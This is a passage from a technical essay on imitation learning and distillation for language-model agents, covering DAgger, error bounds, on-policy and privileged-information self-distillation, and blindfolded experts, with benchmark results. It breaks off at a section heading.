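Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this idea into DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which works in rounds:

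1. The expert does the task, and a first learner trains on her actions by ordinary behavior cloning.
2. The expert and the learner attempt the task together. At each step of round *i*, the expert chooses the action with probability β*ᵢ*, and otherwise the learner does.
3. The expert says what she would do in every situation they reached, including those where the learner acted.
4. The researchers add her answers to the data from all earlier rounds and train a new learner on the whole collection.
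5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and finally keep the learner that does best in a validation test.

The policy that attempts the task in round *i* is therefore

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi_E + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i$$

where π_E is the expert's policy and π̂*ᵢ* the current learner's. The learner helps to determine which situations enter the data, but every action it trains on comes from the expert. The mixing parameter β usually starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0. In the simplest version, it is 1 in the first round and 0 in all the others. A slower decline can help because an early learner makes mistakes that later ones won't, and the expert's answers about those situations are partly wasted.

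Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A policy cloned from a human player didn't improve with more laps of training data, because the player's laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The policy cloned from it often got stuck against an obstacle, where the program had never been. DAgger's early learners got stuck there too, but the program labeled those situations with the correct buttons, and later learners escaped.

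DAgger also collects more labels than cloning does, which might explain the improvement. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) tests this with a robot that retrieves objects from a pile. The robot succeeded 66.7% of the time when trained on 26,373 labels for situations the teacher had reached, and 87.8% when trained on the same number of labels for situations the student had reached. More than quadrupling the labels for the teacher's situations raised success to only 78.8%, so the choice of situations mattered more than the number of labels.

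### How mistakes add up

Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let *J*(π) be a policy's expected total cost. If a cloned learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert reaches, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\epsilon$$

The learner has at most a *T*ε chance of ever leaving the expert's route. Once it leaves, it might get every remaining step wrong, making at most *T* mistakes. With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 50, the chance of leaving is at most one half, so the learner makes at most 25 extra mistakes on average.

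The main term in DAgger's bound grows with *T* instead of *T*²:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

The factor *u* limits the cost of one mistake if the expert then takes over, as *H* did in Swamy and colleagues' bound. The last term doesn't grow with *T*, provided the number of rounds grows with *T*. If the expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of 1, and ε_N is also 0.01, the main term is 0.5. If recovery costs 5, the main term is 2.5. If recovery is impossible, *u* can be as large as 50, and the main term is 25 again.

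These numbers are upper limits, not predictions. Suppose a learner has to keep writing the same letter, A or B, by copying the last letter it wrote, and it miscopies 1% of the time. After a slip, it repeats the wrong letter until it slips again. A formula that Ross and colleagues cite for this kind of problem gives about 9.4 wrong letters out of 50. That is well below the upper limit of 25, but far more than the 0.5 the learner would average if somebody corrected each letter before it wrote the next.

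In the cloning bound, ε covers situations the expert reaches, while DAgger's ε_N is the error of the best available policy across all the situations reached during training, which are more varied and may be harder. If the expert's decisions depend on context hidden from the learner, no available policy imitates her well, and ε_N stays high after any number of rounds.

### The case for plain cloning

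The quadratic bound was long the standard argument for querying the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can often avoid the quadratic penalty if it uses the log-likelihood objective, which language models already use.

Their argument considers whole trajectories instead of single steps. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Until the learner first disagrees with her, both of them go through the same situations, so the chance that it ever disagrees is the same whichever of them is in control. If the total reward for a task lies between 0 and *R*, the learner loses at most *R* times that chance. Log-likelihood training fits the trajectory as a whole, so it reduces the chance of any disagreement directly. With *n* demonstrations and a choice among |Π| candidate policies, the loss in reward is, with probability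 1 − δ, at most

$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound does not depend on the length of the task. With a million candidate policies, 1,400 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the learner loses at most about a tenth of *R*, whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000.

This doesn't contradict the older bound, which limits how bad the consequences can be for a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues ask how many demonstrations the learner needs. They also prove that no method can beat their rate in general, even if it queries the expert and the expert can repair any mistake with little loss.

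The guarantee depends on several assumptions. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then *R* equals *T* and the loss grows with the length of the task, though only linearly. The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does, because a separate policy for each step makes |Π| grow with *T*. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the loss generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

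Most importantly, the expert's policy must be among the candidates. If it isn't, the penalty for longer tasks can return. The developer's policy isn't a candidate for a learner that can't see what she knows about the payments team, so the theorem gives no reason to expect cloning to work on the invoice bug. A small student model may also be unable to represent a large teacher's policy.

Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks didn't increase the loss in experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game. The loss did grow with length in a third task, closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert's policy, which becomes more complicated as the sequences get longer.

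They also describe cases where querying the expert helps for other reasons. An expert's first move may be very hard to imitate, while a wrong first move is easy to repair. A cloned learner has to master the first move, but DAgger can teach it the repair. A developer's choice of which file to open first could be like this. The choice may depend on years of habit, but opening a different file does little harm if the agent knows what to look for next.

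### On-policy distillation and noisy experts

Language models have their own close relative of DAgger, on-policy distillation, which *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) introduced. The student writes an answer or attempts a task. The teacher reads the result and, at each point, computes the probability it would have given to every possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the standard loss for agents, which in simplified notation is

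$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c_i)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid c_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here τ is one of the student's own attempts, *m* is the number of tokens the student wrote, *cᵢ* is everything before token *i*, and π_T is the teacher. This KL divergence puts the student first, so it penalizes the student for writing tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability. Behavior cloning minimizes the version with the teacher first, which penalizes the student for giving a low probability to something the teacher would write. If the student writes a token to which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it only 0.05, the token's score is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes it less likely.

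Training on the student's own text isn't always better. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a controlled comparison on reasoning tasks, found that the reversed form worked better with text the student wrote, while the form that cloning uses did well regardless of who wrote the text.

Still, on-policy distillation often beats supervised fine-tuning in practice, even when teacher and student have the same architecture and the student should be able to represent the teacher's policy. Foster and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain why. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, attribute the advantage to noise in the expert. In their model, the learner wants to do as well as a clean expert but sees only a noisy one, which acts as

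$$\pi_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi_E + \eta\,\nu$$

With probability η, the expert slips and its action comes from a noise distribution ν. A slip early in a recording affects every later situation in it, so the learner needs stretches without slips. If the expert slips on 20% of steps, about one 50-step recording in 70,000 has no slips. Sriraman and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations cloning needs can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−(*T*+2), which is about 110,000 in this example.

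A learner that asks about the situations it reaches itself avoids most of this penalty. Each answer can still be wrong, but a wrong answer doesn't change which situation the learner asks about next. The number of attempts the learner needs grows at most with the square of *T*, and in some cases doesn't depend on *T*.

For an expert who errs on 1% of steps in a 50-step task, the cloning factor is about 1.7, which hardly matters. The explanation therefore applies mainly to long tasks and experts who err often.

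The first experiment used small models that add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write out the intermediate results. The noisy expert had a 20% chance of an error at each token, and after its first error it wrote only random tokens. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than a million interactions with this expert, while Sriraman and colleagues' variant, NAIL, reached perfect accuracy. During practice, NAIL always has the student write its most probable token, whereas standard distillation samples from the student's probabilities, which adds mistakes. With a clean expert, most of the methods worked and cloning learned fastest.

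The second experiment used school mathematics problems, with a one-billion-parameter teacher and a 270-million-parameter student. The sampling temperature controls how random a model's output is. At an ordinary temperature, the teacher solved about 60% of the problems, and all the on-policy methods beat cloning. At a very high temperature, the teacher solved none, and only one version of NAIL learned anything.

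Noise is a good reason to prefer on-policy training, but probably not the only one. Standard on-policy distillation, whose success the theory was meant to explain, failed in both noisy tests. It beat cloning in the mathematics test with the better teacher, where the student was also much smaller than the teacher and may have been unable to represent the teacher's policy. Swamy and colleagues' theorem about hidden context gives another reason, which applies even when the expert makes no mistakes.

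### Handing over partway through a task

A language-model agent's state includes everything it has read and written so far, so it can reach states the expert never visits without changing any files. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far students diverged from the expert on software repairs. They converted the histories of student and expert attempts into vectors and compared their distributions at each turn. The distance between the distributions dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising, although the students had already trained on the expert's attempts.

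In their remedy, on-policy expert corrections, the student starts a task and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert receives the student's history as if it were its own and continues to the end. If the final patch passes the tests, the student trains on the expert's part of the attempt. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the expert then found it, wrote a patch and tested it.

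The larger student was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, and its expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training on 961 corrected attempts and 961 full expert attempts gave a score of 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 34.4% for 2,000 full expert attempts, a relative gain of 13%. For a seven-billion-parameter student with a different expert, the relative gain was 14%. Mixing corrected attempts with full expert attempts worked better than using either alone, perhaps because the student also needs examples of starting a task well.

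The larger student's score depended heavily on which turns and attempts it was trained on. The best mixture scored 40.0%, but when Lauffer and colleagues also trained the student on its own turns before the handover, the score fell to 31.8%, barely above the 31.2% it had scored before any of this training. They also removed attempts that contained loops, such as reading files 20 times in a row, even though some had passed the tests. Keeping the attempts with loops lowered the score to 36.4%.

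Because the expert finishes the task, this method can use tests to discard bad corrections, which is hard to do with DAgger's single answers. But it loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee, since after the handover the expert again determines which situations arise.

Letting the expert finish is also expensive. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) found that a few teacher turns are often enough. On questions that require searching Wikipedia, the benefit leveled off after two or three turns. On household tasks in a text-based simulation, the student learned more from five turns than from one, presumably because a single action doesn't show how to complete a recovery. On the Wikipedia questions and a test of command-line coding, students trained on short continuations outperformed the best cloned model, and the estimated cost of running the teacher fell by 20% and 83%, respectively.

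### Taking turns

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original procedure. At each turn of a software repair, a random draw decides whether the teacher's action or the student's takes effect. The teacher says what it would do in either case, and the student trains on that answer. The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the students were Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters, and the training set had 2,338 tasks. These are the shares of issues each student solved on SWE-bench Verified:

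| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| One handover from student to teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn mixing beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points. Li and colleagues could run only 466 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so these margins amount to 18 and 17 tasks. If we treat the two scores in each comparison as independent, the standard error of the difference is close to 3 points, so either margin could be due to chance. But turn-by-turn mixing also came first for both students on 100 held-out training tasks. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair because reinforcement learning used only 293 tasks.

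The students also had less control than the name DAgger suggests. The parameter β started at 1, fell by 0.2 per round and stopped at 0.6, so the teacher always took most of the turns. At 0.6, the student has only about a 1% chance of taking any given five turns in a row. The students therefore mostly saw recoveries from short lapses, and part of the gain may come from practicing on attempts that a competent teacher kept on track. Ross and colleagues found that relying heavily on the expert in later rounds slowed learning in Mario, but their learner could survive alone long enough to reach useful situations, which a weak software agent often can't do.

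Li and colleagues also compare the training methods by where the situations and the actions come from:

| Method | Who reaches the situations | Whose actions the learner trains on | How much each action counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Expert | Expert | All equally |
| DAgger | Expert and learner | Expert | All equally |
| On-policy distillation | Learner | Learner | By how much likelier the teacher finds it than the learner does |
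| Reinforcement learning | Learner | Learner | By how much better than expected the attempt went |

In the last two rows, training makes the learner's own actions more or less likely, so it can't reinforce asking a colleague if the agent never does so. An expert who answers "ask the payments team" gives the agent that action to copy.

On-policy distillation has a related weakness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States*, note that when the teacher gives a token a low rating, the student's text still continues from that token, so the student gets no example of what would have followed the correction. In their method, the student takes five or ten turns and the teacher then continues for up to five. On ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, this raised a small student's success rate from 19.4% to 40.0%, while on-policy distillation raised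 it to 22.3%. On ScienceWorld, which simulates science tasks, the student began at 0.1%. On-policy distillation left it at zero, and the teacher's continuations raised it to 7.5%. The teacher's own rate was only 15.6%. The method needs only the teacher's text, whereas on-policy distillation needs its token probabilities, which people and many commercial models can't provide.

A teacher can also give bad advice because of what the student has written. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) warns that a student's early errors can produce histories on which the teacher is unreliable. *State-OPD* (2026) found that removing the student's earlier reasoning from the teachers' input helped them continue a task more successfully, especially at later turns. This looks like a second-hand form of self-delusion. If the student has written that no other team relies on the old rounding, the teacher model may treat that as its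 own earlier conclusion and build on it. A more capable teacher isn't necessarily safer, since *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a large gap between teacher and student can turn the teacher's signal into noise.

### Who answers the questions

DAgger needs an expert who can answer new questions and a place where the learner can make mistakes safely. Records of finished work provide neither. A company that buys a bankrupt airline's emails to train a model can't ask the airline's staff what they would have done about an error that only the model makes. A software agent can at least practice on a copy of the code, but there is no equivalent for work that involves a client or a court.

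Questioning people also takes a lot of time. Li and colleagues collected 512 attempts in each of five rounds, which at 40 turns per attempt makes about 100,000 answers. A developer who needed two minutes to read the history and answer each question would spend some 3,400 hours on them, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Short continuations and questions about only the failed attempts would reduce this, but a company would still have to choose carefully which situations to ask her about.

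All of these language-model experiments therefore used another model as the teacher instead of a human expert. This works when the teacher model is good at the task and tests can catch its mistakes, but the student then learns the teacher model's judgment, not the developer's. A teacher model that has no information about the payments team will answer the question about the library confidently and, in 30% of jobs, wrongly. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that their method could also use human experts, which would solve this problem but would again require the experts' time.

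Even the developer's answer gives only an action, not her reasons, so causal confusion remains possible unless somebody asks about cases that would expose it. Her answer also depends on how she understands the question. She may name the right fix from memory if she takes it to mean what she would do herself, but if she takes it to mean what someone with only the agent's knowledge should do, she would probably tell the agent to find out who uses the function.

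## Teachers that see the answer

Questioning a developer about an agent's mistakes takes her time, but her company already has her patches. In 2026, a common way to use such finished work is to show it to a second copy of the model, the teacher, which answers in the expert's place. The teacher sees the task and the solution, while the student sees only the task and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities. The solution is called privileged information because the teacher has it during training but the student won't have it when working alone. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) counts more than two hundred works on the technique by August 2026.

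### One model in two roles

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation for mathematics problems that come with worked solutions. Suppose the problem is to find the derivative of 3*x*² + 2*x* − 5 at *x* = 2. The student writes its own answer. The teacher's prompt contains the same problem, the worked solution (the derivative is 6*x* + 2, so the answer is 14) and a request to solve the problem in its own way. But the teacher only rates the student's answer token by token, as in ordinary on-policy distillation, and doesn't write one itself.

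Write *q* for the problem, *r* for the reference solution, *y* for the student's answer and π₀ for the model before training. In the version that worked best, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid q,r,y_{<n})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,y_{<n})\big)\Big]$$

Zhao and colleagues also cap how much any single vocabulary item can add to the loss, because without the cap, differences in style outweighed differences in mathematics.

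They compared the method with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and rewards the correct ones. After the same number of training steps, self-distillation did better on three competition tests with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, while generating at most 1,024 tokens per answer, against up to 16,000 for GRPO. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when its answers are all right or all wrong, while a teacher gives feedback on every token. Robert and Qader cite a measurement in which a self-distillation step took almost twice as long as a GRPO step, so the savings in tokens don't fully carry over to computing time.

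*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda et al., 2026) applies the idea to agents. Companies that sell access to the strongest models often show the models' actions but hide their reasoning, so other developers get something much like finished work. Penaloza and colleagues turned successful attempts by DeepSeek V3.1 into privileged information *I*: the full tool calls, the tool names alone, or hints that the small model wrote after reading the attempt.

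In their method, π-Distill, the teacher does act. It attempts the task with *I* in view and earns a reward *R*. With π_T for the model that sees *I*, π_S for the same model without it, and *o* for an attempt, the two objectives are

$$J_T = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_T}[R(o)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)$$

$$J_S = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_T}\Big[\frac{\pi_S(o)}{\pi_T(o)}R(o)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)$$

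The first objective trains the teacher to succeed while staying close to what the student would do. The second trains the student on the teacher's attempts, and the fraction corrects for their coming from the teacher rather than the student. Training maximizes α*J*_T + (1 − α)*J*_S. Penaloza and colleagues also tested a form of on-policy self-distillation in which the student makes the attempts and receives the reward minus a penalty for differing from the teacher.

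These are success rates for Qwen3-8B at planning trips (TravelPlanner) and serving customers of a simulated shop (τ-Bench retail):

| Training | TravelPlanner | τ-Bench retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| SFT on DeepSeek's reasoning and actions, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| Self-distillation with a reward | 37.5% | 27.3% |
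| π-Distill, both objectives | 41.1% | 30.6% |
| π-Distill, teacher's objective only | 44.1% | 29.7% |

DeepSeek V3.1 itself scored 45.0% on TravelPlanner. The best result there came from a version that never trained the student directly, so the student must have improved through the parameters it shares with the teacher. Results varied considerably between runs, and each score comes from a run's best three consecutive checkpoints, so the differences between versions of π-Distill may not be meaningful. The lead over SFT on TravelPlanner is harder to dismiss, especially since SFT had access to reasoning that π-Distill did not have.

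### Why practice doesn't close the gap

On-policy training let Swamy and colleagues' learners catch up with a better-informed expert because the learners' observations eventually revealed the expert's extra information. A student that only generates text gets no such observations. At each point in its attempt, the closest it can come to matching the teacher is to average the teacher's predictions over all the solutions the teacher might have seen, and the mutual-information loss remains.

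For the invoice bug, a teacher that has read the patch recommends the library fix with certainty in 70% of jobs and the local fix in the other 30%. The student therefore learns to choose the library fix with a probability of 0.7, as it did when it trained on the patches, even though it reached the decision by itself.

*PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which a perfect teacher has no effect. The task is to write *T* bits, and an answer is correct if all of them are the same. The student picks each bit with a fair coin. Two of the 2^*T* possible strings are correct, so the student succeeds with probability 2^(1−*T*), which is 1/512 for *T* = 10. The teacher sees the student's complete attempt and copies that attempt's last bit into every position, so its own answer is always correct.

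Suppose the student's attempt begins 0, 1, 1. The last bit is a fair coin toss, independent of the first three. Across all attempts that begin this way, the teacher's target is therefore 1 half the time and 0 half the time, which matches what the student already does. The same holds at every position. The teacher and student differ by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on every bit, yet exact distillation leaves the student unchanged.

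The student doesn't need the hidden bit, though, because it could pick the first bit at random and repeat it. Behavior cloning on the teacher's strings would teach it to do this, since every bit after the first equals the one before. It would be wrong to treat the student's own first bit as evidence of the hidden bit, but the error would be harmless here because both constant strings are correct. Reinforcement learning could find the same policy once the student happened to produce a correct string. On-policy distillation misses it because the teacher's recommendation doesn't depend on what the student has written so far.

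An ordinary self-distillation teacher sees a reference solution rather than the rest of the student's attempt, but the example still holds if the reference is one of the two correct strings, chosen at random. Feng and colleagues also show that a teacher helps the student only if, averaged over the hidden information, it favors tokens from which the student is more likely to succeed on its own.

In mathematics, unlike in the invoice bug, the problem determines the answer, so a student that could think for long enough could work out what the teacher was given. We need experiments to find out whether a real student learns to do this or only learns to sound like someone who has the answer.

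### Confidence without the answer

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, which derived the leftover loss, also measured how much a reference solution helps. Its researchers cut off student attempts partway and had the same model continue them with or without the solution. These are the shares of continuations that reached the correct answer:

| Model and original attempt | With the solution | Without it |
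|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, failed | 77% | 37% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, correct | 99% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B, failed | 67% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B, correct | 99% | 97% |

Showing the teacher an unrelated solution didn't help, so its 40-point advantage on the small model's failed attempts came from seeing the correct one. About 70% of the attempts used in training never reached a correct answer, mostly because they hit the token limit. Most of the training therefore used attempts where the teacher relied most on information the student lacked. Self-distillation improved the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models by 3.05, 1.98 and 0.14 points. The teacher's advantage also shrinks as model size increases, so perhaps the larger students had less to gain.

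Some students get worse. Reviews often quote a loss of "up to 17%" from *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026), which used three mathematics competitions to test five models that reason at length before answering. The 17% is the relative loss for the worst-affected model, Qwen3-1.7B, which fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. The other four lost between about 1% and 10%.

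A comparison of four conditions for that worst model is more informative than the headline figure:

| Teacher | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, sees only the problem | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, also sees the solution | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student, sees the solution | 30.8% |

The same larger teacher helped its student when given only the problem, but harmed its student when also given the solution. Both students trained on attempts of up to 4,096 tokens, so short training attempts can't fully explain the harm either.

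Kaur and colleagues trace the damage to places where the reasoning could go several ways, which they define as tokens where the teacher's most likely choice has a probability below 25%. When the teacher could see the full solution, the share of such places fell from roughly 8% to 3.5% in one reasoning model. A teacher that has the solution doesn't need to write "wait" or "maybe", so it penalizes the student for these words. The student then checks and backtracks less, even though it lacks the solution that made the teacher's brevity safe.

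In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often one model used ten such words in its answers to 100 hard problems. The average fell from 182.5 per answer to 8.8 when the model could see a full solution. They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Training on answers written without help left its score on AIME 2024, one of the competitions, nearly unchanged (54.8% to 51.0%), while training on answers written with the solution in view cut it to 20.2%. A company that filtered its data by correctness would have kept all of these answers. The guided answers were also about a sixth as long, which may account for some of the drop. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), fine-tuning the same base model on traces without expressed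 doubt lowered its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 30%, a loss of six problems out of thirty.

These losses aren't universal. Feng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode and tested it on the same three competitions as Kaur and colleagues, but ordinary self-distillation raised its score by 4.2 points. The two groups' methods differed in several ways, including which measure of disagreement they minimized, and neither group isolated the difference that led to the conflicting results.

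Visual tasks show more directly how a student stops looking for information. *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines methods in which the teacher sees an enlarged crop of the part of an image that answers the question. The student sees the whole image, where that part typically takes up about 1% of the visual tokens. The student could get the same crop with a zoom tool, but the teacher never needs to zoom.

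The original model zoomed in on every question. Four published students trained this way zoomed in on 7% to 59% of questions, and agreed with false statements about images 14 to 28 points more often than the original. Some decline in zooming would be welcome, since zooming in on every question may well be wasteful, but the students also corrected fewer of their errors when they did zoom. A more refined teaching signal reduced zooming further. These teachers already see the answer, so they never show how to find it, like the developer who remembers which teams depend on the library and doesn't need to look them up.

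### When the extra information helps

Robert and Qader take from robotics the rule that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from the inputs it will have when deployed. They cite *Learning by Cheating*, in which one driving agent learns from an exact map of the surrounding traffic and a second agent imitates the first using only a camera. The camera shows most of what was on the map, so the second agent could recover that information.

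Feedback on the student's own mistakes also fits the rule. In one reported comparison, a student scored 5.27 points higher when its teacher saw a critique of the student's faulty steps than when the teacher saw the reference solution. In another, a student whose teacher saw error messages from running the student's code scored 48.8% on a programming test, against 41.2% with GRPO. An agent can usually get such messages itself by running its code again.

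The rule doesn't fit every result. Robert and Qader rank a bare final answer as the riskiest thing to show a teacher, since the student can't reconstruct it. But Kaur and colleagues found that a bare answer did less damage than a full solution, perhaps because it gives the teacher less information about which words should come next.

Whether a teacher should see the answer also depends on what the student will be used for. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, Kaur and colleagues' self-distilled models matched or beat the originals, and they fell behind only when allowed more tokens. Kim and colleagues found that self-distillation quickly improved performance in chemistry, where the training covers a narrow range of tasks and new problems resemble old ones. Doubt is most useful on unfamiliar problems, so a company that wants quick, short answers to a familiar kind of question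 could reasonably choose a teacher that sees the solution.

Another option is to avoid situations where the teacher relies on its extra information. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* proposes sampling eight attempts at each problem and training mostly on the shortest correct one. The teacher sees another of the student's attempts instead of the reference solution. The method raised scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three model sizes, but it requires more sampling and teaches nothing about problems the student never solves.

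### Keeping the teacher close and rewarding results

Failed attempts are where a student has most to learn, so other methods keep them and restrain the teacher. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, starts from a model that, after ordinary training with privileged information, justified an answer by citing a "reference solution" nobody had shown it. His remedy consults the teacher twice, once with the first half of the solution and once with all of it. The target *p* for each token *v* is

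$$\log p(v) = \log p_{\text{half}}(v) + \lambda\big(\log p_{\text{full}}(v) - \log p_{\text{half}}(v)\big) - C$$

where *C* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the teacher gives one of them a probability of 1% after half the solution and 90% after all of it. With λ = 0.6, the target is about 37%. Robert and Qader print the formula as a plain weighted average, which would give 54%, but Zhang's original uses logarithms and so gives more weight to the half-informed teacher's doubts.

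The method reduced such shortcuts by 21.7% and beat full privileged distillation by 2.3 points on average across mathematics, code, science and medicine. Zhang limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so the result doesn't show whether the method would protect the long reasoning that Kaur and colleagues studied.

A teacher's advice should help the student succeed as well as stay close to the student, and a reward can test whether it helps. In Feng and colleagues' method, PAST, the teacher sees the student's whole attempt and the reference solution. If the attempt was correct, the teacher learns to leave the student's probabilities unchanged. If it failed, the teacher generates its own continuations and is rewarded for those that reach the right answer, but penalized for text the student would be unlikely to write. The student then trains to match the adapted teacher.

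This brought Qwen3-1.7B to 48.4%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary self-distillation and 40.5% for GRPO. Showing the student's attempt to an unadapted teacher added only 0.6 points, and adapting the teacher without showing it the attempt added 0.1. Training the teacher only on failed attempts gave 45.9%, and training it only on correct ones gave 44.9%, so failures can be useful if the teacher learns how to respond to them. In a single run with a 4B model, the total gain was under one point.

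Training can also reward the search itself. Dai and colleagues reward their student for zooming in on the region that the teacher's crop came from, and they use the questions it fails when answering directly to teach it which ones need a closer look. The resulting 4B model, LEAP, kept 87% of its zoom calls and averaged 82.2% on six tests, 5.5 points above the basic crop-teacher method. LEAP's training requires someone to mark the right region in every training image. For the invoice bug, the equivalent of those marks would be a record of whom the agent should have asked.

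### Blindfolding the expert

All these repairs begin with an expert or teacher who already has the answer. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, instead hide information from the expert so that she has to look for it. In a maze game, the people giving demonstrations saw only their immediate surroundings. In a task where demonstrators steered a robot arm to push a peg into a matching hole, software masked the hole's shape in the camera images. The recordings kept the full view, which reversed the imitation gap because the learner saw more than the person it was imitating.

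The blindfolded players took 51.6 steps per maze, compared with 28.6 for players who saw everything. Learners trained on either group did about equally well in familiar mazes, but those that imitated the blindfolded players did better in new ones. Adding enough demonstrations by players who saw everything to match the total number of steps didn't remove the difference.

For the pegs, one experiment trained the robot on a square and a star and then tested it on two new shapes:

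| What obscured the expert's view | Expert's success | Plus-shaped peg | Elliptical peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate random noise | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy random noise | 58% | 21% | 54% |
| Mask over the hole | 100% | 100% | 96% |

When a demonstrator can see a star-shaped hole, they turn the peg to the right angle and push, so the robot learns how to insert a star-shaped peg. A demonstrator who can't see the hole has to try positions until the peg goes in, and the robot can use that method for other shapes too.

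In Zisselman and colleagues' bound on the learner's loss in new tasks, one term is proportional to √(*I*/*m*), where *I* is the information the expert has about the particular task and *m* is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting *I* to a quarter halves this term, and so does demonstrating four times as many tasks. Hiding information from the expert helps much less if the expert can no longer do the task well, as with heavy noise, and each kind of work may need its own way of hiding it.

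The company could try this by giving the invoice bug to a developer who has never worked on the shared library. She wouldn't know which teams rely on the old rounding, so she would have to search their code or ask someone. A recording of her work would include that question, which is missing from the first developer's patches. P2T's blind solver also had to search for itself, but it had no colleague to ask. The developer would need to be new enough to the library that she can't answer from memory, but experienced enough to suspect that another team might depend on the old rounding.

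## What language-model agents learn from imitation, and how to test it

A model trained on recordings of the newcomer's work might learn to find out who depends on a function before changing it. Or it might learn only that a message to a colleague usually comes before a patch, and send the message without using the reply. Research on language models offers some support for both possibilities.

### Style and ability

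In 2023, many developers hoped to catch up with ChatGPT by fine-tuning open models on its answers. According to *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), this gave the models ChatGPT's style and persona and made them better at following instructions, but improved their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving much less. Crowd workers who compared the answers had trouble noticing this, presumably because a fluent answer with a wrong date looks correct to someone who doesn't know the date.

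ChatGPT's tone appears in every answer it gives, while a particular fact may appear in one answer or none. The tone also depends very little on ChatGPT's knowledge, so a learner can copy it as easily as it can copy the developer's naming and layout.

Later work has made imitation look more useful. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) cites evidence that relatively small models can reason better after SFT on a stronger model's outputs than after reinforcement learning. These outputs usually include the stronger model's written reasoning, so they show more of how it reached its answers than ChatGPT's finished answers did in 2023.

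### When the rules change

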